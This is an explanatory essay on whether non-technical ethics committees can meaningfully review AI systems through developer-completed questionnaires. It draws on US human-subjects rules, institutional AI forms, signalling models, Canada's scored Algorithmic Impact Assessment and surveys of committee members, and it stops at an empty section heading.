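# Can non-technical ethics committees meaningfully review AI systems through structured questionnaires?

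## Ethics committees, their AI questionnaires and what counts as catching a risk

An ethics committee is a standing body that reviews a project for ethical risk before it goes ahead. Hospitals and universities have these committees to protect people who take part in research, and some technology companies now have them for products. A growing share of the material they review concerns artificial intelligence (AI), such as a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, a chatbot that talks to volunteers in a psychology study, or software that transcribes interviews. The committee usually reads what the developers have written about the system rather than running it. The developers are often answering a structured questionnaire, a fixed set of questions or checklist items. Each answer is a developer self-report, meaning a statement that the reviewer has not checked, made by people who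 build, sell or study the system.

Many reviewers have no training in machine learning, the methods by which software derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. A committee is non-technical when most of its members have no training in either machine learning or evaluating statistical models. Whether such a committee can catch real risks by reading questionnaire answers depends partly on who its members are and what powers they have.

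### Who sits on the committees, and their powers

An institutional review board (IRB) is the US committee that must approve regulated research on human subjects. Other countries usually call it a research ethics committee. Hospitals and universities run most IRBs, and commercial firms run some. Section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), *IRB membership*, requires each board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have primary concerns in science, at least one must have primary concerns outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family.

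The same section also requires members to have enough experience and expertise to review the research their institution commonly conducts. This requirement sets no test for what is enough and doesn't mention statistics or computing, though a hospital that regularly conducts AI studies arguably violates it if nobody on its board understands them. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) distinguishes scientists from nonscientists by how their training, background and occupation incline them to view scientific activities, so either a surgeon or a statistician can fill the scientific seat. A board may invite outside experts, but they can't vote.

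Attendance rules can reduce the expertise further. A meeting needs a majority of the members, including a nonscientist, and approval needs a majority of those present. On a board of five, the minimum size, three members can therefore meet and two can approve. Large institutions have bigger boards. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) explained in *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* that its boards have well over five members and that a meeting can go ahead without the chair. The offices that support the boards can be very small. Joel Jiehao Seah, a doctoral student in bioethics quoted in the trade article *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, described some in the United States as "an office of one". Outsiders may soon find it harder to learn who sits on a given board, because federal agencies proposed in May 2025 to drop the membership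 roster from IRB registration, as the research office at Virginia Commonwealth University reported (VCU, 2025).

The current Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, lets an IRB approve a study, require changes before approval, or refuse it (HHS, 2018, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*). The board can later suspend or end a study that departs from the board's requirements or that has caused unexpected serious harm to subjects. Officials of the institution may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one without the board's approval. Certain research of minimal risk (no more harm or discomfort than daily life or a routine examination brings) can go through expedited review, in which the chair or another experienced member can decide alone. That reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the board at a full meeting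 can refuse it.

University ethics boards outside the IRB system have no comparable federal charter. A university usually creates one to consider harm to society at large. It picks the members, typically faculty from several departments, and decides what effect their opinion has. Some boards only advise, but at Stanford, for instance, a faculty panel reviews certain grant proposals, and researchers can't receive the money until the review is finished.

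A corporate review council is a company's internal or advisory body that reviews products or uses for ethical risk. Its members may be lawyers, policy staff, researchers and engineers, sometimes with outside academics, so it may well have more technical knowledge than a hospital's IRB. But it generally lacks independence. Executives write its charter, choose which products it sees and can overrule it unless they have agreed in advance not to. Its objections may therefore be only advisory, whereas an IRB's can block a project.

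### What never reaches an IRB

Even when an IRB does review a study, the Common Rule directs it not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, when weighing risks against benefits. This exclusion matters a good deal for AI because much of the worry about a system concerns what happens after it is deployed. Suppose a team trains a model on hospital records to predict which patients will miss appointments. The board can ask whether the records might leak, but on the ordinary reading it should not consider whether clinics will later use the predictions to double-book poor patients, because that would be an effect of applying the knowledge. The line is less clear when the model already affects participants' care during the study, since harm to them is a research risk.

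Many AI projects never reach that stage. The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), written by the Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center and the commercial review company WCG, opens with seven questions for deciding how much review a project needs. Reviewers ask whether the activity is research, whether it involves human participants, what the AI is for, what they know about the algorithm, whether anyone has analysed its risks, whether the project is exempt, and whether it carries more than minimal risk. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the project generally needs no further review.

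A hospital that trains a model on its own old patient records can leave this path at several points:

- If the aim is only to improve how that hospital works, the project is usually quality improvement. Research, in the Common Rule's definition, is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".
- If the team does want general knowledge but works from records without identifiers, there is no human subject in the legal sense. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects*, notes that the test is whether the researcher could "readily" ascertain who the person is.
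- If the records do carry names, the study may still be exempt, because the Common Rule leaves secondary research on health records to the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, where HIPAA already governs the use. An IRB or privacy board may then see the project after all, but only to decide whether the researchers can go without patients' authorization.

Whether a project needs ethics review also depends on who funds it. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2017), *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, did not extend it to clinical trials without federal funding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of the products it regulates. Institutions decide whether to apply the Common Rule to other research. Northeastern University (2023) states in its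 board's charter that it has not committed to following the Common Rule for all its research regardless of funding, though it applies the requirements by default and uses them as guidance elsewhere. A company testing a chatbot on its own customers with its own money may not need IRB review. Comeau, a speaker quoted in Report on Research Compliance (2024), similarly said that IRBs could begin to expect consent for the datasets used to train medical models but had no means of requiring it of industry.

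Some universities have tried to close part of the gap themselves. In August 2025 the University of Washington revised its interpretation of "human subject" so that some AI research on de-identified data now needs IRB review, reasoning that AI makes it easier to re-identify people. The accompanying guidance covers only projects led from its medical school that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data. Federal policy may be moving the other way. HHS has listed a revision of the Common Rule among its planned deregulatory actions. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, shows a proposed rule on exemptions and IRB oversight in preparation, so the number of exemptions seems more likely to grow than shrink.

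### What the forms ask

Institutions have been writing AI questionnaires quickly, and the forms differ in who fills them in. UC Irvine's *Human Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (1 August 2026) is a worksheet for reviewers, with about forty checkboxes, based on a template from the consulting firm Huron. Board members use it alongside their ordinary approval criteria, but they don't have to complete it or keep it. For most of the boxes, the reviewer considers whether the protocol (the researchers' written plan) "clearly describes" something, such as the intended use, the sources of the training data or the metrics for performance over time. No box contains a threshold, so a protocol that clearly describes a poor metric would satisfy the item as worded. Reviewers could object only if they knew the metric was poor.

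Investigators fill in the form that Northeastern University introduced on 8 September 2025. The university's announcement, *New Form* (2025), gives examples of when they should use it, from AI transcription of interviews to the development of new algorithms. Investigators must explain risks such as bias and hallucination (fluent output that is false) and how they will tell participants about the AI. The form is meant to get the right information to the board at first submission. The university describes it as a pilot and says it does not change expectations about review.

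The MRCT Center's framework is more of a model for others to adapt, and the University of Washington drew heavily on it. After the seven opening questions, it groups prompts by stage of development: discovery, when a team explores data and builds a first algorithm; translation, when the team tests the algorithm's performance; and deployment, when the system can affect participants. Further questions cover human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and consent. The task force behind the framework included IRB directors and ethicists as well as a few engineers and data scientists. It warns that complete information may be unavailable when an algorithm is proprietary, and advises boards to seek consultation on unfamiliar issues. Other bodies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, have their own question sets.

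Across these forms the items fall into three types, which put different demands on a lay reader.

| Type of item | Examples |
|---|---|
| Facts about the system | Where the training data came from and whether they represent the people under study (UC Irvine); the AI's limitations and whether validation was adequate (MRCT Center) |
| Plans to reduce risk | Who will check the data for bias and errors, and how often (UC Irvine); how researchers will respond to unexpected events (MRCT Center) |
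| Classifications | Whether the AI acts autonomously or under human oversight; whether it is "locked" or keeps learning (MRCT Center); whether the use is standard or novel (UC Irvine) |

Factual items have true or false answers, and somebody with access to the system could test many of them. On NC State University's (2025) form, which has some of the more pointed items, applicants must state where the training data come from and how those data are "adequately representative", or else justify using the tool anyway. Most of the difficulty is in judging what counts as "adequately". A dataset can match the study population in age and sex and still contain very few of the cases on which the model fails, and a reader who has never evaluated a model may not think to ask for the error rate in each group.

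A committee reviewing a plan can check only whether it is specific and feasible, because nobody has carried it out yet. Lay members can judge a fair amount of this. If the plan is for a nurse to read every alert before anyone acts on it, for example, they can ask how many alerts and how many nurses there will be. Vague plans are a known problem, and text generators may be making it worse. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* permits researchers to draft their IRB answers with generative AI but warns them of faults the university's staff have seen. When asked how they would obtain consent without coercion, some applicants submitted AI-written text about why consent matters without saying what they planned to do. Others described different study procedures in different parts of the same application. A careful reader can catch both faults without knowing anything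 about machine learning.

Classification questions look the simplest but may matter most, because they determine how much scrutiny follows. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* explains the AI questions included in its IRB application since May 2026. In the first, applicants choose between several "yes" answers and "No use of AI technology, or use limited to supporting tasks". On the form itself (University of Michigan, 2026), a note beside one selection reads "DOES NOT activate any further questions", while every selection below it opens all the remaining questions. An applicant who answers that one item wrongly, by mistake or deliberately, can remove the remaining AI questions from the reviewer's view, although a description elsewhere in the protocol might still reveal the AI use.

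The degree of human oversight works in a similar way. At San Diego State, an application that puts AI in charge of high-stakes decisions about participants "without meaningful human oversight" faces enhanced review and possible refusal. The policy is sensible, but it gives every applicant a reason to report that a human is in the loop. That phrase covers both a doctor who reaches her own diagnosis before seeing the model's and a clerk who clicks "accept" hundreds of times a day. The MRCT Center's framework helps distinguish the two because its prompts also cover how the output might sway a professional's decision and what safeguards keep human judgement in place, though the committee still has only the applicant's own account.

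### Four tests of meaningful review

A completed form shows that somebody answered the questions. For the review to be meaningful, four further things have to happen.

First, the committee notices serious defects. A serious defect is a flaw that a well-informed reviewer would want fixed before the system is used, such as a diagnostic model that misses far more disease in one group of patients, or an oversight plan that no one has time to carry out. The detection rate measures the share of systems with a serious defect that the review flags. Some defects are not technical. For example, a lay member may be as good as an engineer, or better, at judging whether participants deserve to know that their counsellor is a chatbot.

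Second, the committee does not flag everything. A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, which are sound systems that the review flags as defective. If ten of 100 systems are seriously defective, a committee that objects to all 100 catches all ten but also raises 90 false alarms. A committee that objects to half of them by drawing lots will on average catch five of the ten and wrongly flag 45 of the 90 sound ones. A committee shows skill only if it flags a larger share of the defective systems than of the sound ones. A standard request for "more detail on bias" sent to every applicant is therefore not evidence of detection.

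Neither measure can be calculated from a committee's own files alone. The Common Rule requires an IRB to keep minutes that record its votes and its reasons for requiring changes, but those minutes cannot show which approved systems were defective. Identifying those systems requires outside evidence, such as an experiment in which the researchers planted the defects, or an independent test, in which someone other than the developer measures the system's behaviour.

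The third test is whether the objection changes the project or stops it. An IRB has a large advantage over an advisory council here because it can withhold approval. The change also has to address the defect. Rewording a consent form may be the right remedy when participants did not know about the AI, but it does not make an inaccurate model more accurate.

In the last step, the committee learns whether the developers made the change. IRBs can observe the research or send a third party to do so, and they must have a procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the investigators to confirm that nothing material has changed since the last review. But unless the board decides otherwise, a study needs no yearly check if it qualifies for expedited review or if only data analysis remains. Under the University of Washington's scheme, the first two stages of AI development usually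 qualify for expedited review. A board there could therefore ask for a better test of bias during development and, unless it arranged a follow-up, hear nothing more until the team applied for the next stage.

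## What a written answer can reveal in principle

Suppose the developers of a diagnostic model tell a hospital's ethics committee that they found "no significant differences" in the model's accuracy between groups of patients. If that answer is wrong or empty, there are four possible reasons, and the committee cannot tell from the wording which one applies. The developers may not know, because they never measured accuracy for each group. They may be sincerely mistaken, for instance because their test data contained too few older patients for a difference to show. They may be answering vaguely, because nobody has said how large a difference would count as significant. Or they may be concealing a difference they saw.

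A questionnaire can reveal ignorance fairly easily if it lets people admit to it. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for their automated decision systems. They can answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the people served, but must then explain why (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). Without that option, people who lack the facts may guess. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), students completed impact assessment forms for an imagined product, and one reported that the team "made a lot of assumptions".

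A sincere mistake is harder to spot, though not always. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases, Public Services and Procurement Canada rated the effect on people's health and well-being as "moderate", which added two points to the system's risk score. It explained that less repetitive work would reduce stress among the staff. The department seems to have counted an expected benefit as an impact, which made the system look riskier, and anyone who reads the explanation can catch this. But if some patients' records are in both the training data and the test data of a medical model, the model will look more accurate than it is. Developers who haven't noticed the overlap will report the inflated figure in good faith, and nothing in their answer will reveal the error.

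A lay committee can do the most about vague answers, because it can send them back and ask for a number. Concealment is harder to address, because a developer willing to hide a result can also write a clear and specific answer. The committee then needs either outside evidence or some way to penalize false answers.

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models how much a reader can learn from someone with an interest in the outcome. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message that the receiver can't check. The message has no direct effect on either side's payoff, so economists call it cheap talk. The receiver then acts, and both sides know that the sender would prefer a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose with full knowledge. The paper shows that the sender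 will then reveal, at most, a broad range in which the truth lies. As the two sides' interests move apart, the ranges become fewer and the messages less informative, until they carry no information.

In a standard version of the model, applied to a committee, the quality of systems is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The committee wants its trust in a system to equal the system's quality, while the developers always want trust 0.1 higher than that. If the committee believed exact claims, developers with a system of quality 0.5 would report 0.6, and the committee, knowing this, would stop believing them. At best, developers can credibly send one of two messages, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The committee responds with trust of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. Developers with a system of quality 0.3 want trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by switching messages.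 The favourable message covers 70% of all systems. If the developers want trust at least 0.25 higher than the system's quality, the committee learns nothing from their messages.

Many committees mainly decide whether a project can go ahead. If developers want approval regardless of their system's quality, they will give whichever answer leads to approval, and unchecked answers won't distinguish good systems from bad ones. But developers usually share some of the committee's interests. A clinician who built a model for her own ward doesn't want it to harm her patients, and a vendor has some reason to fear a public failure. So we would expect unchecked answers to carry some information, and more when the developers will be affected by how the system performs.

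Written answers can reveal much more when the reader can check them. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyse sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify any claim. Suppose four developers have models with error rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and each knows its own rate and can prove it. If all four stay silent, the committee can only assume the average, about 9%, so the developers at 2% and 5% do better by disclosing. The average among the silent developers is then 15%, so the developer at 10% discloses too. Only the developer at 20% is left, and the committee can infer its error rate from its silence.

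This result holds only if the committee understands the figure, has some way to check it, treats a missing figure as bad news, and knows that the developers have the figure. A non-technical committee may not meet these conditions. If some developers never measured their error rate, the one with a 20% rate can withhold its figure and pass for one of them, and any developer that suspects a bad result has a reason not to measure. A committee can prevent this by requiring every developer to measure its error rate.

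Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns the least credit, but for questions about risk, not knowing counts as low risk.

The wording of a question largely determines which kind of statement a committee gets. "Was validation adequate?" invites an assurance that the committee can't verify. If the committee instead asks for the test report, including the number of patients and the error rate in each group and the name of whoever ran the test, it gets something an outsider could check. Lay members may be unable to evaluate the report, but they can see whether it exists and pass it to someone with the expertise to evaluate it. Canadian departments must be ready to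 supply documentary evidence on request, which should make false answers riskier, but only if someone is likely to request it.

### Risks on paper, in tests and in use

Honest and precise answers still have limits, because some risks don't show in a description at all.

Written answers can reveal some problems. If a study plan has no step at which participants consent to the recording of their sessions, a careful reader will notice. A careful reader can also notice that a model trained on adults is proposed for a children's ward by comparing two paragraphs of the application, provided that the developers have described both the training data and the patients.

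The only way to find a model's errors in subgroups is to run it on cases with known answers and count the mistakes in each group. If a model is right for 77% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 97% of the rest, it is still right for 95% overall. The gap may not be visible in the model's design. Canadian departments must state whether they have assessed performance by factors such as gender, age, race and disability, and whether they found differences. A "yes" means that the department has a test result, which is only as reliable as the test. Researchers have measured large gaps between developers' claims and the performance of products already in use.

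Other risks appear only once people work with the system. Staff may come to accept its output without thinking, which is known as automation bias. Its accuracy may also drift as patients, equipment or working habits change. Before launch, a form can collect only plans for dealing with these problems. The Canadian questions, for example, cover training staff about automation bias and monitoring performance over time. Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics*, connect the work of these committees with the Collingridge dilemma, described in 1981. A technology is easy to change early on, when its social effects are hard to predict, and becomes harder to change as those effects become clearer. Ethics committees usually review a system at the early stage, which is one reason for running trials in steps.

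A written answer can explain how a safeguard is meant to work, but some of its effects can be seen only in use. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the questionnaire that Canada's immigration department completed for software that sorts visitor visa applications. According to the department, officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of a file, so the software should not sway them. A lay reader can understand and approve of that arrangement. But a reviewer would have to study the officers' work to learn whether they still guess the system's assessment, perhaps from the kinds of files that reach them.

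### How much a weak review removes

In a hypothetical example, a committee reviews 100 systems, ten of which have a serious defect. After reading the questionnaires, the members flag three of the ten defective systems and 18 of the 90 sound ones. They pass the other 79, of which seven, or 8.9%, are defective. If they had picked 79 systems at random, 10% would have been defective on average, so reading the questionnaires lowered the share by only about one percentage point.

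Now suppose someone tests all 100 systems and flags eight of the ten defective ones and nine of the 90 sound ones. Of the 83 that pass, two (2.4%) are defective. The test also wrongly flags half as many sound systems as the reading did.

The example fits defects that barely show in the paperwork, and the comparison would come out differently for others. If all ten systems instead lacked a consent procedure, lay readers might catch nine of them, and an accuracy test would catch none except by luck.

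In this example, it would be a mistake to use the questionnaire to decide which systems to test, even though testing all of them is expensive. The testers would receive 21 systems, only three of them defective, and the other seven defective systems would go into use untested. A form that is too weak a basis for approving systems may also be too weak a basis for choosing which ones to examine more closely, yet many institutions use forms to make that choice.

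### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a useful case because its rules for deciding which systems get closer review are public and numerical. The department that wants the system answers the questions, and the resulting score, rather than an ethics committee's vote, determines which safeguards and outside reviews the government requires.

As of 28 May 2026, the rules include 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points and questions about impact for 52. Another 41 questions cover mitigation (measures to reduce the risk) and are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat takes 15% off the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the 169 points, determines which of four impact levels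 the system is assigned. The last column of the table is calculated from these rules.

| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Risk scores that the deduction moves down a level |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | About 44 to 49 points |
| III, high | 51–75% | About 87 to 99 points |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | About 129 to 149 points |

A hypothetical system with 90 risk points scores 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department claims enough mitigation, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system is at Level II. Mitigations reported on the questionnaire can therefore change the level. The Secretariat states that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change it, but that is true only of what a department does after the scoring.

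The lower level brings lighter duties. The required degree of human involvement in decisions increases with the level, and the pay assistant's form, which uses an earlier version of the questionnaire, states that Level II decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement". A drop from Level II to Level I also removes the need for peer review, in which outside experts examine the system. The Government of Canada's guidance on peer review concerns Levels II to IV, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a Level I system used in handling claim recalculations list "None" under both peer review and public notice. A hypothetical system with 48 risk points would fall from Level II to Level I with the deduction, and would no longer need review by the experts who might have found that its claimed mitigations were weak.

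Much of the mitigation score comes from yes-or-no answers. A department completes the questionnaire first at the design stage, when many of the questions begin "Will you", and again before launch, when the wording changes to "Have you" or "Do you". So the department can get the deduction at first by promising measures, but must later report that it has completed them. Even then, one of Johnson and Heidari's students objected that many questions covered only whether a procedure existed, with no standard for what it should contain. The deduction is also the same size whatever the mitigations are, so audit trails and privacy measures could help lower the level of a system whose main problem is that it fails for one group of clients. Measures other than consultation are worth 67 points, so a department could in principle reach the 62 it needs without any points for consultation.

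The pay assistant, still at the design stage, had 54 risk points and 37 mitigation points. Under the older rules that applied, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set the maximum mitigation score at 46, so the department needed 36.8 points to reach the 80% threshold for the deduction. It cleared the threshold by 0.2 points, and its risk score fell to 46. The system was at Level II before and after the deduction, so the department's claims about its safeguards did not affect the level. The same would be true for most possible scores, because they are far enough from a boundary. The deduction also has some merit as an incentive, since it gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early. We think it would be easier to defend if the safeguards were checked first.

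The risk questions also depend on self-report. The immigration department's visa software scored Level II, and the department rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It reasoned that the software sorts applications and automates only favourable eligibility decisions, while officers make every refusal. Das and colleagues compare this with Reddit posts in which applicants described waiting for visas with a job offer about to lapse or a baby due. People who post are not typical applicants, and the posts can't show that the software caused any delay. But they suggest that "impact" means something different to a person waiting for a decision, and the form lets the department choose which meaning to use. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation, so an outside reader has little reasoning to challenge.

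The peer review that Level II required provided more useful detail. Reviewers at the National Research Council, a federal research body, identified the model as a decision tree, a relatively transparent method that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits. They also described how the team had dealt with the small number of refusals in its data. They suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. A committee without technical members could learn from reading this exchange but could hardly have started it.

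### What questionnaires and lay members do well

A questionnaire can do good before anyone reads the answers. If a question about subgroups leads developers to test subgroups for the first time, and they fix the problems they find, the committee will receive a better system and have nothing to flag. The detection rate does not measure this benefit. There is some evidence that it occurs: after completing the forms, Johnson and Heidari's students raised concerns that none of them had listed before.

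Written answers also create a record for which someone can be held accountable. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender faces no penalty for a false message, but requiring a signature can introduce one. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each questionnaire before publication and sign a report confirming that the system complies with the rules. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments of 24 June 2025 strengthened senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring.

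Published answers also reach readers who have their own reasons to examine them closely. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reported that Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them on immigration systems. Immigration lawyers use these assessments as their main public source on how the software treats their clients. A document published with one assessment helped them discover that travel history and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. Outsiders can't learn this kind of thing from answers that stay in an IRB's files. A written record also helps only if the answers are specific, since nobody can later disprove a statement that the developers take fairness seriously.

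The strongest argument for lay reviewers is that a committee must decide several questions that aren't technical. Whether a university should infer its students' moods from their messages is a question of purpose, which an accurate model doesn't settle. A former patient may be well placed to judge whether someone who signed a stack of admission papers really agreed to have her scans used to train a model. People with technical training may even be poorly prepared for such questions. Benoit Deshaies, who worked on the Canadian questionnaire at the Treasury Board, suggested to Kaye that computer scientists with no background in law, human rights or social impacts may be ill-equipped to complete it. He and his colleague Dawn Hall favoured teams that combine these kinds of expertise.

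Assessing fairness requires both measurement and a value judgment. Canadian departments that find a difference in performance between groups must also say whether it is justified. Suppose a model misses 5% of cancers in one group of patients and 12% in another, while the hospital's doctors, working without it, miss 15% in both. Some people would accept the model because it helps both groups. Others would reject it because it creates a gap between them, or would accept it only for a limited period while the developers improved it. Statistical training gives nobody special authority to settle that disagreement, and patients in the group with more missed cancers have a good claim to be heard. But the committee can't have the discussion until someone has measured the error rates of both the model and the doctors in each group.

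## What committee members say they know, and what consultants add

Somebody on the committee has to ask for those error rates and understand the reply. To study whether members can do this, researchers have mainly asked them. Members can often say which parts of an application they find hard, but they can't report a flaw they never noticed. Surveys are therefore better evidence of members' confidence than of their skill.

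### How members rate themselves

Between 14 November and 31 December 2022, Stahl and colleagues surveyed people in Europe who deal with research ethics. They received 261 usable responses, 147 of them from committee members. Respondents could name more than one field; 130 named the social sciences, humanities or arts, and 122 named medicine and health. The large share from outside medicine surprised the researchers, who had assumed that most reviewers come from biomedicine.

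Of the 220 people who answered a question about how specific training should be, 111 wanted training on a technology applied in a broad area, such as AI in healthcare. Only 23 wanted training on a particular technique, such as machine learning, and nobody chose a narrow application, such as machine learning for cancer diagnosis. The researchers suggest that ethical issues may be fairly similar across technologies, in which case committees would not need detailed expertise in each. A member who reviews genome editing one week and a chatbot the next also has good reason to prefer broad training. But whether developers tested a cancer model properly depends on technical details, and members who have never examined such a test may not realise what they would need to learn.

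The survey went out through mailing lists and social media, so its response rate is unknown. It recorded what training people felt they needed but did not test their competence. It is also old for this subject. The paper describes it as predating ChatGPT, though the survey stayed open for a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

*Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts* (Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey from the same EU-funded project. Between February and April 2024, 187 reviewers in Europe responded, 108 of them committee members. Asked what hinders the review of AI research in health, 59% chose a lack of scientific or technical understanding, more than any other factor. A lack of specific guidelines came next at 46%, followed by a lack of ethics expertise at 44%. For research on editing genes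 in body cells, only 38% chose a lack of technical understanding.

Respondents' confidence in assessing AI research in health depended on the topic. 72% felt competent to assess consent, and around 60% felt competent on data protection and privacy. More respondents rated themselves incompetent on bias (21%) than on any other topic, followed by transparency (18%) and fairness (16%). Respondents could also give a middle rating, so the other 79% did not necessarily feel competent on bias.

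Oddly, 59% see technical understanding as an obstacle, but only 21% call themselves incompetent on bias. Some respondents may have been thinking of their colleagues, and others may have chosen the middle rating out of modesty or doubt. Some may also have overrated themselves. "Assessing bias" can mean asking whether the developers thought about it, which almost anyone can do, or judging whether a test included enough patients from each group. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Lukaševičienė and colleagues acknowledge that people with a particular interest in new technologies may have been more likely to respond, so ordinary members could well know less than these figures suggest.

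The training that respondents wanted also does not quite match the obstacle they named. The most popular topic was the ethical assessment of technology research, which 85% rated as useful, while only 57% chose the scientific aspects of the technology.

### Tested knowledge

Tests of members' knowledge give some reason to be cautious about their self-ratings. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge regarding ethics on health research* (2026) tested committee members in Nepal before and after a course on research ethics. More than a third did not know that committees include unaffiliated members. Even after the course, 21.1% did not fully understand the duty to protect participants' confidentiality. The course covered ordinary ethics rules, which members should know best, and did not cover AI.

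A little evidence on AI comes from people who train committees. In *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (2025), Aucouturier and Grinbaum describe three-hour sessions for committee members in France and South Africa. Trainees listened to a presentation for an hour, reviewed mock projects in groups with a checklist for another hour, and then compared their findings. Many members ranked hallucinations as the most serious concern even with newer models, although the trainers thought the problem had mattered more in 2021 and 2022. That is the trainers' judgement, and members could be right to worry if an applicant is using an old or small model. Still, people who know AI mostly from the news could easily give a well-known fault more weight than an obscure one.

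One mock project was an app to coach patients with severe depression. The trainees' main concerns were harm to patients and their autonomy, followed by human oversight. These are sensible priorities that need little technical knowledge. A specialist might add that the app would keep adjusting its model on patients' conversations, so patients would soon be using a different version from the one the committee approved. Aucouturier and Grinbaum collected qualitative feedback on the sessions and did not measure whether trainees found more defects afterwards.

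### What committees ask about

Applicants can at least report which questions committees asked them. *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence Health Research* (2021) reports interviews with researchers who develop AI for health. Only two said that a committee had requested information about the software. Most described questions about data, and one said that committees were "quite happy" if the data were anonymised. This fits the European self-ratings, in that committees ask about privacy, which members feel able to assess, and seldom about the algorithm. The two studies covered different people in different years, so the match is only suggestive.

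According to *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (2023), a review of the literature, most researchers who build these systems acknowledged that committees lack AI-specific proficiency, but many thought their own projects raised the same issues as any other work with large datasets. Applicants have an interest in lighter review, but they will often be right about their own projects. A study that uses AI only to transcribe interviews mainly raises questions of privacy and accuracy, which a lay member can follow. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps decide who gets treatment.

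Committees that lack expertise may also object to projects without good reason. In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026), researchers described how hard it was to explain their models to ethics committees, and one felt that the boards were "trying to be too safe". In *Ethics review of big data research* (2021), Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues warn that committees without the relevant expertise may demand unjustified changes or reject projects outright. A committee could therefore both miss real defects and obstruct sound projects. These interviews don't show how often either happens.

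For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026), Haule, Mloka and Aboud interviewed 15 members and ten administrative staff from ten health research committees in Tanzania. Ten of the 15 members had more than five years' experience on a committee, but only one was an information technologist. The others included doctors, lawyers and pharmacists. One head of a committee's office said that staff could check that forms were complete but that "assessing algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our current capacity". Another said they had no systems for validating datasets. These committees have less money than most European or American ones, though a well-funded board can have the same gap in knowledge.

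### Deference and remit

Members with different backgrounds might make up for one another's gaps in knowledge. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership and Expertise* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence on how research ethics boards find and train members. The search, run in February 2022, found 38 studies, 16 of them from the United States. A minority of the studies found that boards lacked expertise in general, but many more found gaps when a board faced an unfamiliar or complex field, such as data science.

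Several of these studies suggest that lay members, who are neither scientists nor affiliated with the institution, tend to concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientific members for the rest of the protocol. That may work for a drug trial, where the doctor on the committee has often seen similar studies. On an AI project, however, the lay member may be deferring to a doctor who knows no more about machine learning than she does, and each may take the other's silence for approval.

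How members see themselves also seems to matter. One study in the review compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which speak for the people affected by research. The nonscientists described themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory members saw themselves as experts on their own communities. A committee that wants lay members to question an AI system's purpose may have to tell them that this is their job.

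But more knowledge would not fix every failure. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that many committees lack the expertise, training and resources to review AI. The report draws on eight expert interviews and on workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It also lists controversial projects that passed institutional review, including image-recognition systems that supposedly identified homosexuality or criminality from pictures of people.

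A lay reader could object to those projects without understanding how the software worked. The committees may have been limited by their remit, which traditionally excludes how others might use the results. A machine-learning expert with the same remit could have approved the same studies.

### Three ways to bring in expertise

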